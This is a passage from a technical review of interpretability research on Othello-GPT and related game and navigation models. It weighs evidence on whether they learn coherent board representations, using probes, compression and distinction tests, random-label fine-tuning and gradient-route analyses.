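*x*₂/2 + *x*₃/4 + *x*₄/8 + … > 0

The first square after square 1 that isn't yours decides the sum's sign, because its weight is larger than all the later weights combined. The sum is positive if that square is mine, which means the line is flanked, negative if it is empty, and 0 if every square up to the edge is yours. An MLP neuron can compute this sum from the linear board representation, and large negative weights can keep the neuron off when the target is occupied or square 1 isn't yours. One neuron can therefore detect every pattern in one direction from the target, and 304 neurons, less than a sixth of one layer, can cover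 all the playable squares.

This calculation shows that detecting groups of patterns with single neurons is a sensible method for a transformer, but not that Othello-GPT has learned these weights. The model has twice as many pattern neurons as this method needs, and with the stricter threshold those neurons still miss some patterns. Together with the neighbour cue and the clock neurons, this suggests that the model combines nearly exact detectors with cruder rules.

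Even a model with perfect detectors would sometimes play illegally if its moves were drawn at random from its own probabilities, because its final step gives every square some probability. Nanda saw a probability of about 0.002% for each illegal move. With 50 illegal squares per move, that adds up to a roughly 5% chance of an illegal move over a game. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by this kind of random sampling, 115 contained an illegal move. The 7.1% that they report for move 58 is also cumulative, since it estimates the chance of an illegal move at any point up to then. A good part of the illegal play may therefore come from the small probabilities left on illegal squares rather than from faulty rules.

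The few illegal top guesses that Li and colleagues counted are more informative, since a small leftover probability on an illegal move can't outrank a legal move. The 2024 researchers suggest that these errors may come from rare positions that the model's heuristics handle badly, but they didn't examine the errors. An exact legality rule would make the same errors if it received a wrong board, so one would have to check whether the board or the rule was wrong.

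### The neurons that the trees don't explain

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell short of 0.7, but they may still follow rules, because four questions are too few to capture many board patterns. A pattern with three flanked discs has five conditions, and 428 of the 960 patterns have at least that many. These long patterns occur less often than short ones, but a neuron that specialised in them could follow a rule exactly and still be fitted poorly by a tree. A tree could also fit a neuron poorly if the neuron detects short patterns in several directions, because the tree would have too few paths to cover them. Singh and colleagues mention rules with five conditions as a limitation. Deeper trees would show how many more neurons they can explain.

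Other neurons may depend on things that the trees could not test. The move number was not among the inputs, so a tree could detect a neuron that tracks it only indirectly, from which squares were full. Yes-or-no questions are also a poor fit for a neuron that responds to how strongly the model represents a disc as "mine". Such a neuron might help to correct the board or adjust the final probabilities. Singh and colleagues also say that their method cannot capture the mechanism for carrying ownership forward, which is described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*.

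Some of the computation may also be spread across groups of neurons that detect a pattern only together. Each neuron could then look irregular even though their sum follows a simple rule, and decision trees fitted to single neurons would miss that rule at any depth.

A useful experiment would reverse the replacement test by keeping the neurons that the trees fit well and fixing the others in layers 5 and 6 at their average activations. If the model still predicted legal moves well, the known rules would be nearly sufficient for this step. If it failed, the poorly fitted neurons would be essential in ways nobody has yet described. Singh and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results show that the rule-like neurons matter, but not how well the model could predict legal moves without the others.

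## Testing whether different openings to the same board are treated alike

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models using only the probabilities they give to moves, whereas probes, edits and ablations examine a model's internals. In Othello, what can happen next depends on the board and whose turn it is, not on the order of the moves that led there. A model that tracks the board should therefore allow the same continuations after any two openings that reach the same position. It should also distinguish between openings that lead to different positions.

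### Why a high rate of legal predictions proves little

Othello-GPT's top guess is nearly always a legal move, but Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to show that a model can achieve this without tracking anything. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns. They continue until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column.

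If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, regardless of the board, predicts a legal move on more than 99% of boards. Each column can hold between 0 and 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards. Every move is legal on the 1,000⁷ boards with no full column, which make up (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of the total.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence, it has recovered the rules completely. But a model can be nearly perfect at predicting next moves and still have recovered almost none of the rules.

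A model that ignored the moves would usually be wrong in Othello, much more often than in this version of Connect-4, because most empty squares are illegal on most turns. Even so, two different boards can have the same legal next moves. White can play C3, C5 or E3 whether Black opens with D3 or C4, so confusing the two openings would not make a model's next prediction any worse. It could make the following prediction wrong. If White replies C3, Black can play B3 after the D3 opening, because B3 and D3 then enclose the white disc on C3. After the C4 opening, D3 is empty, so B3 is illegal.

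### Compression and distinction

The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about *finite automata*, which are systems with a finite number of states in which each move leads from one state to exactly one other. Othello is such a system. The theorem implies that one can define its states without looking at a board, by treating two sequences of moves as leading to the same state if they allow exactly the same continuations.

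*Compression* tests whether a model treats two move sequences that reach the same board alike. The openings D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 both leave Black with C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4, and White with C3 and E5. White can then play C5 or E3. If the model allows a continuation after one opening but not the other, it fails the test for this board.

*Distinction* tests whether a model tells two different boards apart where their legal continuations differ. For example, the model should allow the reply C3 after either D3 or C4, but should allow C3 followed by B3 only after D3.

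A neural network gives every move some probability, so the tests need a cutoff. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above 0.01, and a continuation as accepted if every move in it is. Let *L*_W(*q*) be the set of continuations that are legal from position *q*, and *L*_m(*s*) the set that the model accepts after the opening *s*. For openings *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to *q*₁ and *q*₂, define two "boundaries":

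- *B*_W contains the shortest continuations that separate the positions. Each is legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and becomes legal from both if its last move is removed.
- *B*_m contains the shortest continuations that separate the openings according to the model. Each is accepted after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂, and becomes accepted after both if its last move is removed.

The scores are then

recall = |*B*_W ∩ (*L*_m(*s*₁) \ *L*_m(*s*₂))| / |*B*_W|

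precision = |*B*_m ∩ (*L*_W(*q*₁) \ *L*_W(*q*₂))| / |*B*_m|

where the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In the compression test, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the same, so no difference is real. Precision is therefore 0 if the model makes any difference between the openings, and Vafa and colleagues set it to 1 if the model makes none.

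### The scores on Othello

The full boundaries are far too large to compute, so the researchers sampled them. For compression, they simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had reached by different routes. They let the model play 30 continuations from one opening to the end of the game, using only accepted moves, and checked whether it also accepted every move after the other opening. A single rejection meant a score of 0 for that pair. For distinction, they compared different boards at the same move number, again with 30 sampled continuations. They ran each test 1,000 times on the two models that Li and colleagues had trained:

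| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's score of 0.98 is impressive. Each pair of openings is tested with thirty continuations of about 50 moves each, which gives the model about 1,500 chances to fail, and it passed all of them for 98% of the pairs.

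However, the test covers only part of the game. Othello has about 390,000 possible eight-move sequences, so two out of 1,000 random games rarely share a board after that, and nearly all the pairs must differ only in their first few moves. The continuations run to the end of the game, but by then both versions have had the same moves for a long time. A stricter test would use different move sequences that reach the same board in the middle of the game. A rule like L1N421's, which depends on the latest move, would then fire for one sequence and not the other.

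The distinction scores are also less informative than they look. Two boards picked at random from the same stage of different games usually differ on many squares, so the legal next moves on one board are often illegal on the other. For such pairs, the test comes close to measuring next-move accuracy again. Boards that differ by the colour of one disc, or that allow the same next moves, would be harder to tell apart.

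A model could score perfectly on both tests without representing the state of all 64 squares. Near the end of a game, the colour of some discs can no longer affect which moves are legal, so the model wouldn't need to encode those colours.

### A common misreading

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Othello model trained on synthetic games, which is the one most other researchers have analyzed, recovers the true world model. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that Othello-GPT has no coherent world model. EM360Tech, for example, reported that the model could predict valid moves but had not developed a coherent understanding of the rules. That claim applies, at most, to the model trained on championship games.

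The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract covers "all domains" and describes the models' world models as "far less coherent than they appear", while most of the Othello results for the synthetic model are in an appendix. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* is more careful and reports that one of the models formed a coherent world model for Othello. The same group's 2025 fine-tuning test may have added to the confusion. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that Othello models did badly on that test at inferring the whole arrangement of discs.

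Vafa and colleagues' further claim that existing measures show the two models performing similarly seems too strong. Li and colleagues had already found that the championship model's top guess was illegal about 500 times as often as the synthetic model's, and that the best probes misread over five times as many squares for the championship model. The new tests make the contrast much starker.

### Is the championship model failing, or just playing well?

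The championship model's compression score of 0.00 doesn't necessarily mean that it fails to recognize when two openings lead to the same board. It was trained on games between people who were trying to win, so it should give a terrible legal move a low probability, such as 0.1%, and the test then counts that move as rejected. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and point out that training on skilled games doesn't teach a model to separate illegal moves from bad ones.

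For the synthetic model, 0.01 is a sensible threshold. The model should give each legal move a probability of 10% when there are ten and 4% when there are 25, and it usually gives illegal moves far less than 1%. Few moves fall near the threshold, so small changes in probability rarely push one across it.

A model of skilled play has no such gap, because its probabilities for legal moves range from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and some will fall close to 0.01. If a mediocre move gets a probability of 0.011 after one opening and 0.009 after another, the model fails the test even though it has treated the openings almost identically. If each of the 1,500 sampled moves independently had a 1 in 200 chance of such a mismatch, the model would pass about once in 1,800 attempts. A score of 0.00 is therefore compatible with a model that treats the two openings nearly alike.

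Distinction scores also fall, in both recall and precision. A continuation drawn at random from the legal ones will often include a bad move, and recall drops if the model rejects that move on both boards. Precision drops if the model accepts a move on one board but rejects it on the other because it is bad there, rather than illegal.

Even an ideal predictor of human play might fail the compression test, because the order of the moves may carry information about the players. If strong players prefer one route to a position and beginners another, the best prediction of the next move depends on the route, even though the legal moves are the same.

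Vafa and colleagues did vary the threshold in another experiment, with models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. For a model trained on shortest routes, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.000001 raised compression precision from 0.08 to 0.70, although distinction recall stayed below 0.3. They don't report the same check for Othello, so it's unclear how much of the championship model's 0.00 comes from the threshold.

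### Replacing moves during a game

A separate experiment avoids the problem. The model plays out a game by always choosing its most probable move, but on each turn the researchers have a fixed chance of replacing that move with another legal one, either a random one or the one the model ranks lowest. The score is the share of games in which the model never plays an illegal move. This test needs no threshold, and a preference for good moves can't explain a failure, because the model's top choice only has to be legal.

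| Chance of replacement | Championship, random | Championship, lowest-ranked | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The replacements barely affect the synthetic model, as expected, since it was trained only on random legal moves. The championship model almost never completes a game once a tenth of the moves are random. So the objection explains some of the championship model's low scores on the other tests, but the model does have trouble with legality.

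The drop from 1.00 to 0.05 still exaggerates how much the replacements hurt, because the model has many chances to fail in each game. With 10% of moves replaced, the model chooses 54 of 60 moves. If its errors are independent, completing 5% of games legally corresponds to an error rate of about 5.4% per move, close to the 5.17% that Li and colleagues measured on ordinary tournament games between people. With half the moves replaced, the same calculation gives about 14%, so stranger positions do make the model worse.

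The unusual result is then the perfect score without replacements. A model that always plays its favourite move from the same starting point produces the same game every time, so this score may rest on very few different games. Those games also follow the lines that the model finds most predictable. (Chess models trained on human games show a similar pattern, as Balogh and Jelasity found: they look reliable until someone starts them from random openings.)

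The championship model may still represent the board despite these results. Its best probe error rate, 9.4%, is about six wrong squares per position, which could easily make an illegal move look legal. The experiment can't distinguish between poor tracking of the board and adequate tracking combined with poor application of the rule for legal moves.

### More games or more varied games?

The two models have the same design, so the difference between them must come mainly from the training games. The championship model was trained on about 112,000 games and the synthetic model on 20 million, nearly 180 times as many. The games also differ in the moves they contain. MIT quotes Vafa's explanation that random play exposes a model to the full set of possible moves, including the bad ones that champions would avoid.

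This is plausible because the model learns little from tournament games about the positions that follow a blunder, and a legal move that no strong player would choose looks much like an illegal one, since neither appears in those games. But the comparison changes size and variety together, so it can't show which matters more.

In chess, Balogh and Jelasity found that training on more games made models harder to push into illegal moves, whether the games were random or skilled.

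The taxi models suggest that size is not enough by itself. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another, with about 17 times as many parameters, learned from 31 million routes that were shortest once the researchers had added simulated traffic. It scored no better overall:

| Training routes | Number | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
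| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Training on random routes instead of shortest ones made a large difference, with only three times as much data and the same size of model. For Othello, the obvious experiment would be to train one model on 112,000 random games and another on 20 million games between strong players, which a good Othello program could generate.

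### How Othello-GPT breaks the rules

The tests by Vafa and colleagues ignore illegal moves with small probabilities, either because they fall below the threshold or because they are not the model's favourite. Cao and colleagues looked at these moves in the synthetic model and sorted them by the rule they break:

- R1: the square is already occupied.
- R2: the square is empty, but the move doesn't flank anything.
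- R3: the move would be legal if it were the other player's turn. This is a special case of R2.

The 7.1% chance of an illegal move by move 58, a running total over the game, works out at a little over 0.1% per move on average, shared among all the illegal squares. The synthetic model can therefore pass tests with a threshold of 1% and still break a rule in 115 of 1,000 sampled games. (The 7.1% is lower than 11.5% partly because games leave the average after their first illegal move, and the games that remain are the ones where the model was doing better.)

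The researchers then tested whether probes could detect an illegal move from the activations after it. They took real positions from 800 games, replaced the move played with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the residual stream after the sixth layer. On held-out games, a probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (50% by guessing). A probe with four options (legal, R1, R2 or R3) was right 78% of the time (25% by guessing). It was least accurate on occupied squares.

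This is a little surprising, since the model never saw an illegal move in training, and training did not require it to record whether moves were legal. The model may not have such a record. A legal move always flips at least one disc, and probes can read flips from the activations, so the absence of a flip would reveal many R2 violations. A disc placed on an occupied square might still trigger the model's rules for flipping its neighbours, which could be why R1 violations are harder to detect.

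Cao and colleagues also report that the probe directions for R1, R2 and R3 all point away from one another, which they attribute to the categories being mutually exclusive. But they first subtracted the average of the four probe directions from each one. This makes the four add up to zero, so they tend to point away from one another whatever they represent.

Finally, they tried to detect illegal moves without training on any examples of them. Let *z*ₜ be the 512 activation values at move *t*. The length of the step from the previous move is

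*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖

The detector scores each step by how many standard deviations shorter it is than the average for the same move number in legal games. It then takes the average score over the four moves starting at *t* and subtracts the average over the four moves before. A high result means that the steps have suddenly become shorter than usual, possibly because a move that flips nothing changes less of the board.

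They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for R2 and 0.60 for R1, while the probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. With the best of eight types of sparse autoencoder, measuring the steps between features instead of raw activations raised the detector's overall AUROC to about 0.75.

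The detector works better than chance but would be of little use as an alarm. At the cutoff that Cao and colleagues consider best for the raw activations, it catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. When the model samples moves from its own probabilities, only about one in 500 is illegal, so there would be more than 200 false alarms for each illegal move caught. The detector also needs the three moves after the one it is judging, so it can't flag an illegal move until the game has already continued from it.

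## Retraining experiments: which squares the model learns, and why

A model can predict every legal move without knowing the whole board. Suppose E1 is empty, F1 holds an opponent's disc, G1 holds a disc belonging to the player to move, and the corner, H1, holds a disc of either colour. The player can move to E1 because this encloses the disc on F1 between E1 and G1, whatever the colour of the corner disc. If that colour also makes no difference along the H column or the diagonal, two boards that differ only in that corner have the same legal moves.

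The corner's colour can matter one turn later, though. After the move to E1, the discs on E1, F1 and G1 all belong to the player who just moved. If D1 is empty, the opponent can play there and flip all three, but only if the corner disc is the opponent's.

*Next-move grouping* is a coarser description of the board that puts all positions with the same legal next moves in one group. The openings D3 and C4, for example, fall into the same group. A program that updated its board after every move couldn't store only the group, because later updates would soon depend on disc colours that the group leaves out. A transformer might be able to use the group alone, since it can go back to the full list of moves each time. So it isn't obvious why Othello-GPT would learn the colour of a disc that has no effect on the next move.

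### Random labels for boards

The compression and distinction tests looked only at the moves of a finished model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead trained models further on a new task, to see which description of the board they would fall back on. They call the method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. In Othello the test works like this:

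1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all openings that lead to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
3. Record the labels that it predicts for other openings.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Since the labels follow no pattern, there is no right answer for a board that wasn't among the examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore ignore accuracy and compare the model's predictions for pairs of openings:

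- *Agreement* is how often the two predictions match when both openings lead to the same board.
- *Separation* is 1 minus how often they match when the boards differ.

They rescale both agreement and separation so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Without rescaling, even ideal separation would be about 0.5, because two independent coin flips match half the time. A model that always predicts the same label has perfect agreement and no separation, and a model that guesses at random has the reverse.

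In random games, two openings rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A model could therefore score well just from which squares had been played. To prevent this, the researchers chose one common board after ten moves and used only reorderings of the moves that lead to it. This gave them 210 openings, or 2,100 sequences counting every shorter beginning.

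They tested a transformer, two older recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also passes a running state from one move to the next. "Untrained" models began the labelling task with random weights, and "pretrained" ones had first learned to predict Othello moves:

| Model | Agreement, untrained | Agreement, pretrained | Separation, untrained | Separation, pretrained |
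|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining on Othello left the transformer's agreement unchanged, within the margin of error, but lowered its separation from 0.843 to 0.624. The pretrained transformer didn't treat two routes to the same board more alike, and it was more likely to give different boards the same label. Yet its top guess was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models don't use the board as a starting point for new tasks.

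The untrained transformer's agreement of 0.708 is strange, since a network with random weights has learned nothing about flips. The full ten-move openings all fill the same squares, but the shorter beginnings don't, and two short beginnings that fill the same squares will often lead to the same board. The agreement may therefore still come from the squares played. If so, the precaution removed only part of the shortcut, and agreement is a poor measure of how well a model represents the board.

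### Which boards do the models merge?

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were relying on next-move grouping, so they compared pairs of different boards that have the same legal moves with pairs that don't. The transformer's separation was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the others. All five designs showed a statistically significant gap in this direction.

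However, next-move grouping can explain only a tiny part of the transformer's low separation. The overall score of 0.624 is an average over both kinds of pair. If *s* is the share of pairs with the same legal moves, then

0.458*s* + 0.625(1 − *s*) = 0.624

which gives *s* ≈ 0.006, or at most about 1% after allowing for rounding. Nearly all the pairs had different legal moves, and the transformer separated those much less well than the untrained network separated boards in general. Something else must account for most of the drop. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

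Even the gap between 0.458 and 0.625 may have another explanation, since boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common than other pairs do, and a model might confuse them for that reason. Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would help settle this, as would the same split for untrained networks, which the paper doesn't give.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to output the whole board, then checked the predicted board and the legal moves that follow from it. The predicted board was often wrong but still gave the right legal moves. In the example they show, it has several errors, yet allows exactly the same moves as the real board. They describe the model as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

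According to their caption, these results are for Mamba, not the transformer, so they are not direct evidence about Othello-GPT. Linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT almost perfectly without fine-tuning. Some errors would also be harmless by chance, because many discs have no effect on the next move. Showing that the model favours the squares that matter would require comparing its errors with the same number of errors placed at random.

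### What can random labels reveal?

The test's definition of perfect separation may penalise a model for storing the board sensibly. To score 1, a model must label any two different boards independently, even if they differ by a single disc, as a lookup table with one entry per board would. But probes suggest that Othello-GPT stores the board as many facts about single squares, and a learner that builds on such facts will usually give similar boards the same label. None of the published replies described below raises this objection.

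A small example shows how large the effect could be. Write a board as 64 numbers, with 1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty, and label it by whether a randomly weighted sum of those numbers is positive. Take two boards with 14 discs each that differ only in the colour of one disc. They get different labels with probability

arccos(12/14)/π ≈ 17%

That is a separation of 0.34 on the rescaled measure, where 50% counts as 1. This labeller is given the exact board and would still appear to merge boards. Its overall score would be higher, because pairs of different boards in the test differ by more than one disc on average, but it would be useful to know what a simple classifier trained on the true boards would score.

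By the same reasoning, the untrained networks' high separation is not a sign of success, because noise also separates boards. The untrained RNN has the highest separation in the table, at 0.990, but the lowest agreement.

Pretraining did help on tasks where the labels depend on the board in a simple way. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to judge which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and how Black stands on the edge squares. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for the untrained one. Counting discs requires the colour of every disc, including those that don't affect the next move, so pretraining must have given the model something useful for the task.

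Vafa and colleagues also say that models with better scores on the random labels did better on these three tasks. They combined the two scores into a ratio, agreement / (1 − separation), and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but leave out the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten models gives almost the same sizes with minus signs, which means that models with higher ratios tended to do worse. This is partly due to the untrained RNN, whose nearly random answers give it a ratio of about 23 while all the others are below 5, but the correlations stay negative without it. The random-label scores therefore don't seem to predict how well a model will do on a real task about the board.

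One of the paper's extra checks supports it more clearly. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's separation rose to 0.853, but its agreement fell to 0.578. If the model had learned the labels board by board, more examples should have raised agreement, since more of the tested boards would have appeared with a label. This assumes that the labelled and tested boards overlap, which is likely with only 2,100 sequences. The model seems to have used other information as well, perhaps the latest move or the order of play. Its activations contain this information as well as the board, and random labels don't indicate which to use.

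So the test is better evidence of what a model defaults to when it has little information than of what it has stored. Vafa and colleagues would probably accept this, since they set out to measure how models learn. They also cite the 2024 report on Othello-GPT's heuristics as support, but that report is about how the model computes the board, not whether it has one.

### Published replies

The replies so far address other parts of this line of work, not the Othello test. In the main experiment of the 2025 paper, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits. After fine-tuning to predict gravitational forces, it produced forces that fit no sensible law. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated this experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and attributed the failure to the fine-tuning. Forces predicted by a linear probe on the unchanged model had a correlation of 0.91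 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's predictions. Fine-tuning had altered the deeper layers and made speed and distance harder to read from them.

Fine-tuning can add information that a model lacked, as well as destroy information it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that the original model predicted the explosions badly, and a linear probe could hardly recover their energy from it, with a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71.

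Fine-tuning on random labels could also damage Othello-GPT's board representation, but the evidence is mixed. Vafa and colleagues varied the length of fine-tuning. The transformer's agreement fell from 0.775 after 10 training steps to 0.703 after 100, as one would expect if the representation slowly deteriorated. But its separation was already low after 10 steps, at 0.585, and later rose slightly.

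In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model had not properly learned Newton's laws, and attribute this to its training. The model received positions as tokens from thousands of separate bins, with nothing to indicate which bins were neighbours. It also had access to a long stretch of each orbit, which let it fit an ellipse instead of calculating forces. Neither explanation applies well to Othello, because its squares really are separate and a player needs the whole game to work out the board.

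In the most relevant reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the 2024 taxi model trained on random routes, whose predictions had implied an incoherent street map. They found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, which is next-move grouping in another setting. They sorted 4,516 intersections into 104 groups by legal turns, and 91% had representations closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Yet the activations also identified the exact intersection 99.7% of the time, and editing them to indicate another intersection usually changed the model's next turn to suit that intersection.

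The grouping even seems to help, because if the model briefly mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and the model can recover its position from the earlier part of the route. During training, the model appeared to learn the groups first and the differences within them later.

Beckmann and colleagues take this as evidence that grouping is compatible with an accurate internal map. In Othello, two boards with the same legal moves could likewise have similar but distinct representations. A probe trained on many games could then tell them apart, while a model fine-tuned on 100 labels might not. Nobody has checked whether Othello-GPT represents boards this way.

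It is also unclear whether these results apply to the original Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues' transformer has 12 layers, 768 numbers per position and about 85 million parameters, more than three times as many parameters as the original. The training data are similar, and it would be surprising if a larger model failed to learn a board that smaller ones learn easily. But Vafa and colleagues report no board probes for their transformer, and nobody seems to have run the random-label test on the original. Running both tests on one model would show whether an accurate board and low scores occur together.

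### Three routes by which training shapes a feature

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, start instead from the fact that models do learn features like the corner disc, and ask what in the training could have caused this.

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time. Each adjustment follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which the prediction errors change fastest. Take the residual stream at move 20, after some layer, and suppose it contains the colour of the corner disc. Training can affect how well it does so in three ways:

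- *The immediate prediction.* If the colour helps to predict move 21, training strengthens it. Rofin and colleagues call this direct learning. In the example at the start of this section, the corner has no effect on the next move, so this route gives no reason to store it.
- *Later predictions.* When the model predicts move 22, its attention heads can look back at move 20 and copy the colour from there. Errors in later predictions can thus improve what the model stores now. The researchers call this pre-caching.
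- *Shared weights.* The model uses the same weights at every move. In many other positions the corner does affect the next move, and weights that learn to compute its colour there will also compute it here. The researchers call this circuit sharing.

To separate the three, they calculate gradients twice, once normally and once while treating the residual stream at the chosen place as a fixed number. The second calculation leaves out every effect that passes through that place. Let *L*ⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at move *j*, ∇*L*ⱼ its normal gradient and ∇*L*ⱼ* the gradient with the residual stream fixed at move *i*. Then

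immediate = ∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ᵢ*

later = Σ (∇*L*ⱼ − ∇*L*ⱼ*), summed over all *j* other than *i*

shared = Σ ∇*L*ⱼ*, summed over all *j*

Adding the three lines cancels the starred terms and leaves the full gradient, so every adjustment is exactly the sum of these parts.

Rofin and colleagues first tested their ideas on toy problems. In one, the model reads ten random tokens and must then name the token that most often followed "A". It needs one attention step to mark the tokens that follow an "A" and another to collect them. A normal model solved the problem 99% of the time. When the researchers stopped later errors from influencing what the model stored at earlier tokens during training, accuracy fell to 76%, because marking a token has no immediate use.

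They did the same with Othello. Without the route through later predictions, training was less stable, the model predicted moves less well, and probes recovered much less of the board. Copying colours from earlier moves, as Maar describes, would need this route, since the model must store a colour at one move before it can copy it at a later one.

### Measuring the influence of each route

Blocking a route changes the whole model, so the researchers also measured the three influences during normal training. This takes two runs. After the first, they train linear probes on the finished model, which gives a direction *w* for each square. Then they train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same games in the same order. At every step of this second run they compare the current activations *r* with the final ones *r*\* along the probe's direction:

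mismatch = ½(*w* · *r* − *w* · *r*\*)²

A route's influence is the rate at which its part of the adjustment reduces this mismatch. Suppose the final value of *w* · *r* is 1.0, the current value is 0.2, and one route's part of the adjustment would raise it by 0.1. The route's influence at this step is about 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If its part would lower the value, the influence is negative. The route's total influence on how the model came to represent the square is the sum of its influences over all the steps.

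For each position, Rofin and colleagues call a disc useful if flipping it would change the set of legal moves, and useless if it wouldn't. They leave out empty squares. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the total influences:

| Route | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate prediction | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
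| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For discs that don't affect the next move, the immediate prediction has no reliable influence, as expected. The other two routes have a positive influence, so the model learns these discs too. Judging by the interval midpoints, most of that influence comes from shared weights, and the total is about half as large as for discs that do affect the next move.

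Linear probes also recovered the relevant discs better than the irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues think that the deepest layers depend more on the immediate prediction. This is consistent with the design of a transformer, in which the computation at later moves can't use the last layer's output from earlier moves, so later predictions can't shape that output through that route.

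The evidence comes from one training run of a fairly small model, with 6 layers and 256 numbers per position, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Rofin and colleagues measured influence at every fourth move and only for the 16 central squares, which exclude the corners, where the clearest examples of irrelevant discs occur. They also describe the results for individual squares and moves as noisy.

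The definition of a useless disc is also a little too broad. If two lines each make the same move legal, flipping a disc in one leaves the move legal, so the discs in both lines can count as useless, even though a model needs at least one of the lines to predict the move. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Accurate probes and merged boards

Rofin and colleagues present their results as an explanation of the 2025 findings. Training on the immediate prediction favours the discs that determine the next move, so the model represents those best, and boards with the same legal moves end up harder to tell apart. The other routes preserve information about the remaining discs, so probes can still recover them. Ordinary training can therefore produce both an accurate board representation and a tendency to group boards by their legal next moves.

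This fits the difference between 0.458 and 0.625 in the transformer's separation. It doesn't explain why separation was also low for boards with different legal moves, which made up nearly all the pairs.

The size of the effect also needs explaining. Probes on the full-size Othello-GPT are 99.5% accurate, so they misread about one square in every three boards. Even if all these errors fell on irrelevant discs, most boards would still be read correctly in full, so one board could rarely be confused with another.

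The difference may lie in how strongly the model represents each disc. A probe trained on many games can amplify a weak signal until it is as useful as a strong one. A model fine-tuned on 100 random labels has little chance to do this and will mostly use whatever already varies most in its activations. If irrelevant discs produce weaker signals, the probes would be almost perfect, but the fine-tuned model would still tend to treat boards that differ only in those discs alike. Neither paper tests this, but an easy test would be to compare how far the activations move along a square's probe direction when its disc matters for the next move and when it doesn't.

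## Chess: the same tests on a harder game

Most of the evidence so far comes from Othello models trained on random games. Chess has more kinds of pieces and stricter rules, and people have recorded billions of games. Researchers have read and edited the internal board representations of chess models that receive only lists of moves, and have tried to make these models play illegal moves. The results conflict more than the Othello results.

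### Asking about one piece

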